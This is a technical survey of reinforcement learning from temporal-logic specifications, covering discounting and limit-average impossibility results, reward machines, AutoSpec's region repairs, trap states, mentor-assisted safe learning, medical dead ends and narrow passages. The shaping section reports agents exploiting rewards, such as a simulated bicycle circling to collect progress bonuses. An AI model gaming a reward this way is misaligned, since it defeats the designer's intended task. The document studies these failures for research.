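Removing the discount is less safe when there is no deadline. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a two-state example in which the agent can stay in state 0 or move to state 1, and must eventually reach state 1. Because the agent can always move at the next step, staying and moving both have the highest possible value. A policy that simply picks a highest-valued action may therefore stay every time and never reach state 1.

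### Why no discounted reward works in every environment

One could raise γ until the safe route becomes optimal, but for "eventually reach GOAL" no value of γ is high enough for every environment. Alur and colleagues prove that, for a certain small set of states and actions, every discounted reward makes the wrong policy optimal under some transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the entire history.

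Their proof uses an environment that we can picture as a choice between a ramp and a lift. The ramp takes the agent to GOAL with probability p and otherwise drops it into a dead end. If the agent chooses the lift, it waits in a lobby, and at each step the lift comes with probability q and takes it to GOAL. Suppose we fix a reward and a γ that are meant to work for all p and q.

1. Start with a ramp that always works and a lift that never comes. The ramp satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the lift with probability 0, so the ramp must earn a higher return, by some margin m.
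2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all further rewards add up to less than half of m.
3. Now let the lift come with a probability so small that the agent will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. The lift policy reaches GOAL with probability 1, since it has unlimited time, but its return is still clearly below that of the ramp.
4. Finally, let the ramp fail very occasionally. It now satisfies the specification with probability below 1, but if failures are rare enough it still earns the higher return.

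The policy that maximizes the reward therefore takes the ramp, although only the lift is optimal for the specification. This can happen even when the ramp usually fails. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on arrival and q = 0.001, the lift policy is worth about 0.089, while a ramp that fails nine times out of ten is worth 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099.

Unlike the impossibility of PAC learning, this result does not depend on sampling. Even a learner given the exact values of p and q would return the ramp policy, because the reward was chosen independently of them. Alur and colleagues say the proof also adapts to safety specifications.

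For any single environment, a high enough γ exists, and several published translations rely on this, but the required value depends on the unknown transition probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a formula for calculating a sufficient γ from upper bounds on how runs behave in the environment. For a gate that opens at random, bounds of 10, 10 and 1 give γ = 1 − 1/(10 × 1 + 10) = 0.95. Someone has to know or assume these bounds, just as the engineer had to supply a minimum transition probability for the jammed doors.

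### Averaging over an endless run

Another way to add up rewards is the limit average, which is the average reward per step as the run goes on forever. For "eventually reach GOAL", Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives 0 at each step until the agent reaches GOAL and 1 at every step from then on. Because a finite delay doesn't affect the limit average, a run that reaches GOAL has an average of 1 however late it arrives, and a run that never reaches it has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the specification. For "never enter O", the machine gives 1 at each step until a violation and 0 afterwards.

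This approach runs into trouble with specifications such as "keep returning to the charger forever". Suppose a reward machine gives 1 for each step at the charger. A policy that returns every thousandth step satisfies the specification with probability 1 but averages only 0.001. Another policy tries to park at the charger permanently, which works 90% of the time and otherwise breaks the robot. It averages 0.9, so it scores higher despite satisfying the specification with probability only 0.9. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only labels such as "at the charger" has a similar problem. Because the machine has finitely many states, long enough gaps between visits will always lower the average.

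They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can, for every LTL formula and a larger class of specifications.

Their result requires the reward to have memory. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, it never stops for petrol again, so its average reward equals that of a car that never stopped. No memoryless reward can distinguish the two, even if its designer knows every transition probability.

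The machine that Le and colleagues construct searches for a loop that the agent can follow forever while satisfying the formula, or more generally for a set of states with one prescribed action in each. In the charger example, this could be a circuit through the corridor and back. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step of the circuit, not just at the charger, so a long circuit receives as much reward as a short one. The reward stops if the agent deviates from the prescribed actions, because otherwise an agent could idle in the corridor and receive the full reward.

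Whether a set of states is closed in this way depends on which transitions are possible. The machine is not given these in advance, so it records each transition that occurs and updates the circuits accordingly. An agent that has lost its reward can regain it after discovering a new transition. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's expected average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability and that the best achievable values of the two are equal. So a policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

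The record makes the machine enormous. With nine rooms and four moves, there are 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 conceivable transitions, so there are 2³²⁴ (about 3 × 10⁹⁷) possible records. If somebody supplies a list of the possible transitions, as the floor plan did for the two-door room, the machine needs to be only about as large as the formula's automaton.

### Convergence without a stopping point

Le and colleagues answered a second open question by showing that an algorithm can learn optimal policies for all LTL formulas in the limit. In round k, the algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, with a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². This works for the same reasons as the staged method for reachability, except that a rising γ has to pass an unknown threshold, instead of a falling guess at the smallest transition probability.

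For the two routes above, the risky one still has the higher discounted reward in round 100, where γ = 0.99, and the safe one has the higher reward only from round 404 onwards. A user who doesn't know the routes cannot calculate that round, and there is no bound on how many samples the algorithm needs to find a good policy. Limit-average reward is not PAC-learnable either, so the translation cannot provide such a bound.

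The 2024 theorem shows that, with probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal. This is stronger than convergence in value only, which is how Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result. They rightly object that the proof does not relate that round to the properties of the environment, and that Le and colleagues did not implement the algorithm. The staged method avoids rewards, but it also gives no way to tell when it has finished.

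### Extra reward for progress

A single point at the end of a run does not distinguish a run that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress. Designers therefore often add shaped reward, which is extra reward for progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a simulated bicycle to show how this can go wrong. The agent receives -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal to speed up learning. A step forwards now earns 2 and a step back earns -1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip. Without discounting, this eventually earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported the same problem in a real experiment in 1998, when their agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

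The remedy is to charge for moves away from the goal as well. One assigns a potential Φ(s) to each state and adds, for a move from s to s′,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of N steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted sum of these extras is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), so if Φ is 0 wherever a run can end, the total is the same for every policy. In the bicycle example, a step back now loses the 3 that the step forwards gained, so going in circles earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form always keeps the optimal policy, and that no other form does so in every environment.

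The potential at the end of a run affects which policy the learner prefers. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use as their potential a margin that is positive when the run so far satisfies the specification and grows with how comfortably it does so. They do not reset this potential to 0 at the end, so, apart from a penalty for safety violations, the learner maximises the expected final margin. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60% of runs, with a margin of 1, and fails in the rest, with a margin of −0.05, while another always succeeds with a margin of 0.2. The learner prefers the first policy because its margin averages 0.58, even though it fails in 40% of runs.

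Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge this problem. They prove that the satisfaction probability is at least the expected score divided by the highest possible score. If the highest possible score here is 1, this lower bound is 58% for the first policy but only 20% for the second, even though the second never fails. However, in a deterministic environment where a run with a positive score exists from almost every start, any policy that maximises the return satisfies the specification with probability 1. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its expected return is in general only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

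### Distance and walls

Reward shaping can prevent a learner from finding the optimal policy even when it leaves that policy unchanged. Suppose the robot is at corner B in the nine-room building and earns reward for reducing its straight-line distance to GOAL. It drives up to the wall between B and GOAL. The way round begins with a move into the bottom-centre room, which is further from GOAL, so every small change of course earns less reward.

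*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses a reward of this kind: 500 for reaching the goal, −1 per step, −2 per collision, and twice the reduction in distance to the goal. A step of one unit directly away from the goal earns −3, whereas standing still earns −1. The 500 outweighs the penalties of even a long detour, but the learner discovers this only if it completes one.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied the problem in a two-dimensional maze. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and otherwise a penalty equal to its final distance from the goal. Over five training runs, agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, consistently learned to move into a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal.

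Their solution runs the policy twice from the same start and gives each run extra credit for ending far from where the other one ended. If both runs end at the same wall, ending there loses its advantage. The method also mostly ignores whichever run ended closer to the goal, unless that run reached it. With these changes, PPO found the goal in all five training runs, using the same maze and the same definition of success.

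A better potential, such as walking distance through the doors, would also help by leading the robot round the wall, but the designer would need a floor plan to calculate it. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy, which would make learning easy but is roughly what the learner is trying to find.

### Which faults belong to the translation

The translation from specification to reward is at fault if the two rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Here, the risky route earns 0.72 and the other route earns 0.37, but the risky route satisfies the specification less often. A better learner would only find the risky route more reliably, and rewriting the formula would not help because it already ranks the routes correctly. The fix must instead change the discount, when the reward is given, the machine's memory or the bonus.

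The distance bonus is a less clear case, because it can leave the best policy unchanged and a learner that explores more widely might get past the wall. The failure still comes mainly from translating the specification into a reward when a different bonus solves the problem with the same specification and basic algorithm, as in the maze.

For tasks with a fixed time limit, one can check for a wrong ranking by measuring satisfaction probabilities directly, or rule it out by using the undiscounted point for success. Using this reward would not fix the problem of a pit inside MID, because the robot earns the point exactly when it satisfies the formula, and under the formula a robot at the bottom of the pit has reached MID.

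## Target regions that contain trap states

Suppose the specification START → MID → GOAL defines MID as the whole middle room, and one corner of that room has a pit that the robot can drive into but not out of. DiRL rewards the START → MID policy only for reaching MID safely. The pit is part of MID, so driving into it earns the same reward as stopping next to the door that leads to GOAL.

If 95% of runs reach MID, half of those end in the pit, and 90% of the rest reach GOAL, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 43%. If the writer redraws MID to exclude the pit, the robot may miss the smaller target more often. If 90% of runs still reach MID and 90% of those reach GOAL, the task succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Redrawing MID raises the success rate as long as more than 47.5% of runs still reach it.

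More training does not help with the original region. On START → MID, a policy that often lands in the pit scores 0.95 and one that avoids it scores 0.90, so a better learner would choose the first policy more reliably. Discounting further favors the pit if it is closer than the safe part of the room.

The low score appears on the other edge, MID → GOAL, which succeeds in only 45% of runs, while START → MID seems fine at 95%. Jothimurugan and colleagues train each edge from the states in which the previous policy arrives, so half of the training runs for MID → GOAL begin in the pit, and no policy for that edge can score above 50%.

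The formula is still correct. A run that ends in the pit never reaches GOAL, so it violates the specification, and a learner rewarded only for completing the whole task would rank the two policies correctly. The problem comes from training the first leg separately. But DiRL can learn long tasks only because it splits them into legs, so the practical remedy is usually to redraw the region.

### Traps and unreachable places

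The pit is a trap state, meaning that the agent can no longer reach the goal from it. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a trap as a state that is not a goal state and from which every action leads, with probability 1, to another trap state. This definition is circular, and the empty set also satisfies it, so one has to take the largest set of states that fits. In the paper's example, a robot that should push an object across a table pushes it off the edge. The robot can keep moving its arm until the run ends, but it can't complete the task.

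Traps often carry no penalty. The robot in the pit receives zero reward at each step, just as it does everywhere else before GOAL, so the reward does not show when the run was lost. With a time limit, ordinary places can also become traps late in a run. For example, a robot that needs 50 steps to reach GOAL cannot get there with only 40 left.

A target region can also include a place that the agent cannot enter, such as a sealed cupboard in the middle room. This can misdirect the learner, because a reward for getting closer to MID might draw the robot up to the cupboard wall, much as the distance reward did at corner B. The cupboard doesn't add bad starting states for the next edge, because no run ends inside it.

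This can happen in another way in the set-up that Ambadkar and colleagues use for AutoSpec. Their agent in the nine rooms observes its position and the angle and distance to the goal. The program picks the goal at random from the target region. If a fifth of that region is sealed off, the agent cannot reach the goal in one run in five.

Recorded runs enter a trap state but never leave it, so one can recognise the trap only by looking at what happens on the next edge. An unreachable region, by contrast, has no recorded arrivals.

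### Two ways to redraw a region

AutoSpec has one repair for the target of an edge and another for its start. Both use runs that the learner has already produced.

ReachRefine takes the states inside the target region that appear in the sampled runs and computes their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. The new target is the part of the old one that lies inside the hull. If the region is 10 metres wide and a wall seals off the last 3, all the sampled states lie in the first 7 metres, and so does the new target.

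PastRefine redraws the start. For MID → GOAL, it works as follows:

1. Run the current policy from many states in MID and record which runs reach GOAL.
2. Find a hyperplane that separates the starting states of the successful runs from those of the failed ones. On a flat floor this is a straight line, and in three dimensions it is a plane.
3. Create a new node for the part of MID on the successful side, and give it the same incoming edges as MID.
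4. Replace MID → GOAL with an edge from the new node to GOAL.

The learner then trains a new policy from START to the smaller region. The old MID stays in the graph for any other edges that use it. Both repairs only shrink a region, so any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one.

A straight line across the corner can separate the pit in the corner from the good starting states. A pit in the centre of the room is harder because good starting states surround it, so no straight line can separate the two groups. A line just to the left of the pit, for example, would discard every good state to the right. Chance can also mix failures with successes, since a run from a good state can fail. The pseudocode for PastRefine gives no rule for cases where no separating hyperplane exists.

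### How the experiments worked

Ambadkar and colleagues compared DiRL on its own with DiRL plus AutoSpec. Both used PPO to train the edge policies, which were neural networks with two layers of 64 units. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds. For each point on a learning curve, they trained separate policies for that number of steps, such as 80,000, 100,000 or 120,000. They then ran each edge policy 1,000 times and multiplied the success rates along the best path.

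With 1,000 test runs, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so luck in testing cannot explain the large gains below. The five training seeds are a bigger source of uncertainty. The error bars show the variance across seeds instead of the usual standard deviation, which makes the results look steadier. If the success rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01, so the bar is a tenth as long.

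The AutoSpec experiments used a required satisfaction probability of 0.99, set deliberately high so that the algorithm would keep trying to improve the specification. None of the repaired nine-room tasks reached that level. The algorithm as written keeps a repair only if the repaired edge's satisfaction probability exceeds the threshold, so the experiments must have used a more lenient rule to show these gains.

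The published results for the two repairs in the nine rooms are:

| Repair | Fault in the specification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachRefine | The goal region includes a blocked room | 15% | 85% |
| PastRefine | The start region includes states from which the goal is unreachable | 40% | 80% |

### Can the hull leave out a trap?

The paper's main text and appendix describe the ReachRefine experiment differently. In the main text, the agent enters the trap part of the goal region and cannot escape, while the appendix says only that one room in the goal region is blocked. But a SpectRL run has already succeeded once it enters the final goal region, so getting stuck there should not make it fail. The 15% makes more sense if the agent could not enter the blocked room and spent many runs trying. If so, the increase to 85% is good evidence that ReachRefine can remove an unreachable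 part of a target, but little evidence about traps.

There is also reason to doubt that ReachRefine can remove a trap that the agent often enters, because its pseudocode collects every state of the target region that appears in the sampled runs. In the example with the pit, half of the arrivals are in the pit, so the pit is inside the hull of these states and stays in MID. A pit in the centre would stay even if no run had entered it, because the hull of the states around it would include it. ReachRefine can drop a pit only if it lies towards the edge of the region and no sampled run has entered it, in which case the pit has not yet hindered learning.

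The choice of edge to repair also matters. At a threshold of 0.9, START → MID would pass with its 95%, so AutoSpec would try to repair only MID → GOAL. ReachRefine would then redraw GOAL, which has no fault. PastRefine is the repair that changes MID based on what happens next, and it matches the paper's opening example, in which AutoSpec finds problematic starting states in MID and removes them. ReachRefine could also be changed to keep only the arrivals from which the next policy succeeds. That would deal with the pit in the corner, but not with one in the centre.

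### Are the bad starts still counted?

The gain from PastRefine could partly come from a change in what the experiment measures. According to the appendix, the program samples the agent's starting position from the region at the start of the edge. If PastRefine removes the bad half of that region, the test runs no longer start in that half.

Suppose a policy reaches the goal in 80% of runs from the good half of MID and never from the bad half. The same policy then has a success rate of 40% when starting positions are spread evenly over MID, and 80% when they are all in the good half. These match the published figures, so a better score on this edge doesn't by itself show that the robot has learned anything.

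The repair raises the success rate of the whole task only if the robot can steer itself into the good half of the old MID. Before the repair, the robot has a 95% chance of reaching the old MID and a 40% chance of succeeding from there, so it completes the task in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of runs. After the repair, it has an 80% chance of succeeding once it reaches the good half. If it reaches the good half in 90% of runs, it completes the task in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of runs. If it cannot control where it enters and reaches the good half in only 47.5% of runs, the success rate stays at 38%.

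The experiment used a task of the form "MID, then GOAL". According to their general description, the plots show the product of the success rates along the best path from start to goal. If that product includes the new edge into the smaller region, the 80% already accounts for failures to reach that region, and the gain is real. The paper doesn't break the 80% down by edge, so it's unclear whether the new edge is included.

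The objection is stronger when the bad states belong to START, because the environment decides where a run begins. If the robot starts in a walled-off corner in one run out of five, those runs fail under any specification. The definition of the abstract graph therefore requires the initial node to cover every possible starting state. PastRefine may shrink MID, because the robot can aim for the states that remain, but shrinking START would only hide failures.

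### A robot arm and an invisible wall

Ambadkar and colleagues also tried both repairs on a simulated robot arm. The arm has to move its gripper to a red region and then to a green region while avoiding a wall. The state contains the positions of the gripper and the goal but no information about the wall, so the learner can discover the wall only by running into it.

AutoSpec applied ReachRefine to the first edge and removed the part of the red region behind the wall. On the second edge, PastRefine kept only the part of the red region from which the arm could reach the green one. The learning curves improved on both edges. This is a clearer test than the nine rooms because the first edge has a part the arm can't reach, the second has starting states that lead to failure, and the expected repair worked on each.

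The task's state consists of six numbers, the coordinates of two positions in three-dimensional space, although the researchers present the task as a test in a high-dimensional space. The robot arm on which Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL, which had to grasp and lift a block, has a state of 25 numbers. Convex hulls get harder to estimate as dimensions are added, because a fixed number of sample points covers less of the space, so success with six numbers may not carry over to 25.

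### Changing the reward instead of the region

Li and colleagues keep the target region unchanged and learn a reward that discourages the agent from entering traps. Their method starts from successful demonstrations and later adds the agent's own runs, including the failures. It labels each state in a successful run with a positive number and each state in a failed run with a negative one, then trains a neural network to predict the labels. The network's output is the reward.

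The size of a label grows with time, because later states are more likely to be in the trap or at the goal. At step t of a run with T steps, it is

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1))^t,

where the designer chooses α. With T = 100 and α = 0.05, the label is 0.04 at step 10, 0.51 at step 30 and 0.98 at step 50. States near the start of a run, which successes and failures share, therefore get small labels that tend to cancel out. States in the pit appear only in failed runs and get a strongly negative reward.

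The method outperformed existing ones on eight benchmarks, two of them mazes with hidden traps. Unlike a hull or a hyperplane, a neural network can also mark a pit in the middle of a room. But the method treats the last state of every failed run as a trap, even if the agent ran out of time one step from the goal. It also needs successful demonstrations of the task, and in the trap mazes the agent received 35.

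### When there is no second run

With all of these methods, the agent learns about a pit by falling into it. That is acceptable in a simulation that allows resets. Without resets, a single fall can end learning because the agent cannot get out.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe the standard example, "Heaven and hell". The agent has two actions. One takes it to heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other takes it to hell, where it receives 0 forever. It cannot leave either place and doesn't know which action leads where.

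The usual measure of failure here is regret, the total reward that the best policy would have collected over T steps minus what the learner collected. Suppose the learner chooses action 1 with probability q:

| | Expected regret if action 1 leads to heaven | Expected regret if action 1 leads to hell |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | T |
| Always action 2 | T | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability q | (1 − q)T | qT |

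The two entries in the last row add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Every learner has some value of q, because it must choose its first action before seeing any evidence. Over a million steps, it therefore loses at least half a million points, on average, in one of the two versions. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, traces the example to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work and concludes from it that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every environment, because some mistakes are permanent.

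This resembles the room with the two jammed doors, where the doors opened so rarely that no fixed number of samples was enough for every building. The obstacle here is instead that the learner never gets a second try. Each action works the first time, and two tries with a reset between them would reveal everything.

Most of the theory avoids the problem by assumption. One common assumption is that the environment is communicating, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other state, which rules out traps. Another approach is to judge the learner only on what it does from its current state onwards. As *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) acknowledges, an agent that has fallen into a trap then counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can meet this standard only if it explores so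 much that it eventually falls into them.

### Asking for help

An agent that can't safely discover the traps by trial and error has to learn about them from someone who already knows where they are. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand any single decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent observes the action and its result. The advisor never enters a trap state and has at least a small probability of choosing the best action, but may otherwise be mediocre.

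Kosoy's algorithm begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and drops those that the evidence makes very unlikely. At regular intervals it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

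The heaven and hell problem then becomes easy. The advisor would never take action 2 under one hypothesis, or action 1 under the other. The agent cannot confirm that either action is safe, so it delegates its first decision to the advisor, and the advisor takes it to heaven.

For larger problems, Kosoy proves that if the agent plans over a horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the regret grows at most in proportion to h^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most in proportion to h^(1/4). Leaving out constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of about 1,000 and 10 delegations. At 100 million steps, the regret is about a million, or 1% of the total possible reward, with 100 delegations. The constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, and the theorem covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

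A robot with continuous coordinates never sees exactly the same state twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to infinitely many states by letting the agent reuse advice in similar situations. Before taking an action, the agent finds the nearest state in which the mentor recommended that action. If that state is more than a set distance away, the agent asks again and follows the mentor's advice.

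Using advice from a nearby state is safe only if nearby states call for similar behaviour. Plaut and colleagues assume that using advice from a state at distance d raises the risk of disaster by at most L × d, for some fixed L. If L is 0.1 per metre, advice from 20 centimetres away adds at most 0.02 to the risk. A pit with a sharp edge makes this assumption hard to satisfy, because driving forward may be harmless at one point and fatal a few centimetres further on. Either L has to be very large, or the measure of distance has to treat the two points as far apart.

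Under this assumption and some standard technical ones, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret per step and its rate of asking for help both fall towards zero. They measure regret against the mentor's run from the same starting state, so an agent that ends up in hell while the mentor goes to heaven has high regret even if it then acts as well as it can. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreversible mistakes and no resets.

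The guarantee weakens quickly as states get more complicated. For states described by n numbers, the bounds on total regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Again leaving out constants, the share of steps on which the agent may have to ask is:

| Numbers describing a state | Share after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
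| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, and part of it takes a lot of computation. It also learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores rewards, so it cannot surpass a mediocre mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can. Both results show that the impossibility in the heaven-and-hell example depends on the agent having no mentor.

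### Dead ends in hospital records

Researchers can't let a learner try treatments on patients to find out which ones are fatal, so Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for traps in existing records. They defined a medical dead end as a condition from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their data covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records were divided into four-hour steps and contained 44 measurements and 25 possible treatments, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

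The researchers trained two neural networks to estimate the value of each treatment. The first used a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, without discounting. With this reward, a treatment's value is minus the probability that the patient dies even with the best possible care afterward, so in a true dead end every treatment has a value of −1. The second network used a reward of +1 for recovery and served as a check.

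These values lead to a rule for avoiding dead ends: the probability of choosing a treatment should be at most 1 plus its value on the first network. A treatment with a value of −0.8 should be chosen no more than 20% of the time. The rule can be applied without knowing which treatment is best, which the records may be too limited to show.

In patients held back for testing, the method flagged as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of non-survivors stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The researchers also concluded that 2.7% of non-survivors had entered an unavoidable dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

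That last figure looks less certain in absolute numbers. The test set had 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors, so these rates correspond to about eight flagged patients who died and five who lived. The flag identifies people in great danger, but since some of them survived, it doesn't show that death was unavoidable.

The thresholds support the same conclusion. A true dead end has a value of −1, but the first network raised a red flag at −0.25. This threshold applied to the median of the 25 treatment values instead of the highest, to limit the effect of estimation errors. A patient could therefore have a red flag while a dozen treatments still had estimated values above the threshold.

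The records also can't show what would have happened under a different treatment. They count a case as a death if the patient asked for treatment to stop or staff disconnected life support. If doctors withdraw care because they consider a patient beyond saving, the data will seem to confirm that the patient was in a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends or using them to deny treatment, and they had not tested the method on another hospital's records.

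## Narrow passages and safety limits

Even with well-drawn regions, the agent can fail on the way from one to the next. Suppose the direct way from MID to GOAL leads through a narrow door, while a detour leads through a wide one. The direct way takes 20 steps, with a 95% chance at each step of avoiding a collision. The detour takes 60 steps at 99.5% each. A run that collides violates the specification, so the satisfaction probabilities are

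0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for the narrow door and 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74 for the detour.

The formula correctly ranks the detour above the route through the doorway. But its safe set excludes only the door frame, so it doesn't keep the learner out of the doorway. If the writer had excluded the doorway too, only the detour would remain.

The writer might also forget to mention collisions. A robot that scrapes the door frame and carries on then satisfies the formula, and the route through the narrow door scores 100%. Training cannot reveal this mistake, because it scores every run with the same formula.

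### Why a learner keeps the first route it finds

A learner compares routes at its current level of skill. Suppose it has practiced the narrow door many times and is 95% safe per step there, but has hardly tried the detour, where it is 97% safe per step. It then succeeds on the detour with probability 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%, against 36% through the door. A method that reinforces whatever succeeds more often will choose the detour less and less, so it gets little practice there. The detour succeeds more often than the door only when its safety per step passes about 98.3%.

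Discounting also favours the short route, but with γ = 0.99 the fully trained detour would still be ahead, by 0.41 to 0.29. DiRL's graph search doesn't help here, because both routes belong to the edge MID → GOAL, which has a single policy. DiRL would compare the two doors only if the specification named them as separate regions.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) includes several tasks with this kind of temptation, built from the video game Doom. In one, the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave quickly. It can take a staircase, or leap and lose health in the fall.

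Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, tested safe-learning methods on a floor with one, two or three rooms. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 per step. Each step inside certain cells also counted towards a separate safety limit of 5. Most methods succeeded in one room, but only one method passed 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. The researchers suspect weak exploration. Extra rooms also make the goal harder to find, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from learners settling on an early route.

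### Passages that random search misses

The narrow door may instead be the best or only route, and then the difficulty is finding it. Researchers in robot motion planning studied this problem in the 1990s. A motion planner uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to look for a collision-free path. Many planners pick positions at random, discard those where the robot would collide with something, and join two positions if the straight line between them is free. This produces a network called a roadmap, which the planner searches for a path.

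With uniform sampling, the chance that a point lands in a passage equals the passage's share of the free space. For example, suppose two square rooms with 10-metre sides are joined by a corridor 10 metres long and half a metre wide. The corridor covers 5 of the 205 square metres, or 2.4%, so a planner needs 122 points for a 95% chance that at least one lands inside it. Halving the corridor's width roughly doubles the number of points needed.

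Area alone can mislead, however. Hsu, Latombe and Motwani (1999), in *Path planning in expansive configuration spaces*, introduced the notion of expansiveness to describe spaces that a random roadmap captures well. It depends on what points can see, where two points see each other if the straight line between them is free. Hsu (2000), in *Randomized Single-Query Motion Planning in Expansive Spaces*, defines it with two fractions, α and β:

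- The lookout of a region is the set of its points that see at least a fraction β of the free space outside the region.
- The space is expansive if the lookout of every connected region makes up at least a fraction α of that region.

If both fractions are large, a random point is likely to be a lookout point, and each lookout point reveals a lot of new territory. In the two rooms, much of the other side is visible only from points near the mouth of the corridor or in line with it. Hsu shows that α and β are both on the order of the corridor's width divided by the side of a room, which is 0.05 here.

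According to one of his lemmas, k lookout points together cover at least a share 1 − e^(−βk) of the reachable space. With β = 0.05, 60 lookout points cover at least 95%. If one sample in 20 is a lookout point, finding 60 of them takes about 1,200 samples. Halving the corridor's width makes lookout points half as common and also halves β, because each one covers less of the space, so the estimate quadruples. These are worst-case figures.

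Expansiveness also explains why some tight spaces are easy to cross. Hsu describes a room divided by a strip of many small obstacles. The gaps between them can be arbitrarily narrow, but there are so many that α and β stay large, and in his experiments the planner crossed the strip easily. A passage that is tight in several directions is much harder. If a gripper has to match a slot in height, sideways position and angle, and the slot allows a twentieth of the range for each, only 1 in 8,000 combinations fits.

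Such passages are still hard for planners. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2023) compares eight planners on six scenes with narrow passages. The best two solved three of the scenes almost every time, and no planner got a snake-like robot through a twisted pipe.

### What carries over to a learning agent

Narrow passages are also hard for an untrained agent, which moves more or less at random and so rarely hits a small opening. From 5 metres away, a door half a metre wide takes up about 6 of the 360 degrees in which the robot could set off. A version of Hsu's definition for robots with momentum replaces "can see" with "can reach with a few constant control inputs". This version is closer to the learner's situation, because a moving robot cannot always go back the way it came.

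A planner can place a point inside a corridor without travelling there, but a learner has to drive there. If an untrained robot has an even chance at each step of staying clear of the corridor walls, it gets through ten steps about once in a thousand attempts. A planner can cross the same corridor with one straight line. DiRL can restart from states it has already seen, which narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, because some run still has to reach a state before DiRL can restart from it.

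Planners also use methods that depend on checking for collisions without actually crashing. *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025) describes a method that looks for two nearby points that are both inside obstacles. If the midpoint is not inside an obstacle, it probably lies in a passage. A learner would have to crash twice to run this test.

A planner only has to find a path through the door once, but a learner has to get through reliably, with slipping wheels, in most of 1,000 test runs. Hsu's estimate also assumes that new points come evenly from all the territory covered so far. A learner's samples follow its policy, so once it has settled on one route, it keeps returning to it. Its chance of trying the other door can then fall almost to zero, even if that door is wide.

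### Fencing off the places where runs fail

AvoidRefine is the part of AutoSpec that adds a missing safety limit. For an edge with a low success rate, it redraws the safe set from the failed runs:

1. Run the current policy many times and keep the runs that end outside the safe set.
2. Take the last k states of each of these runs.
3. Pool the states from all the runs and compute their convex hull.
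4. Remove the hull from the edge's safe set, and train a new policy.

In the nine-room test by Ambadkar and colleagues, the shortest path led through a narrow door below the goal, where the agent often failed. With k = 10, the new forbidden area blocked that door, and the agent learned to enter through a wider door at the side instead. The satisfaction probability rose from 30% to 75%.

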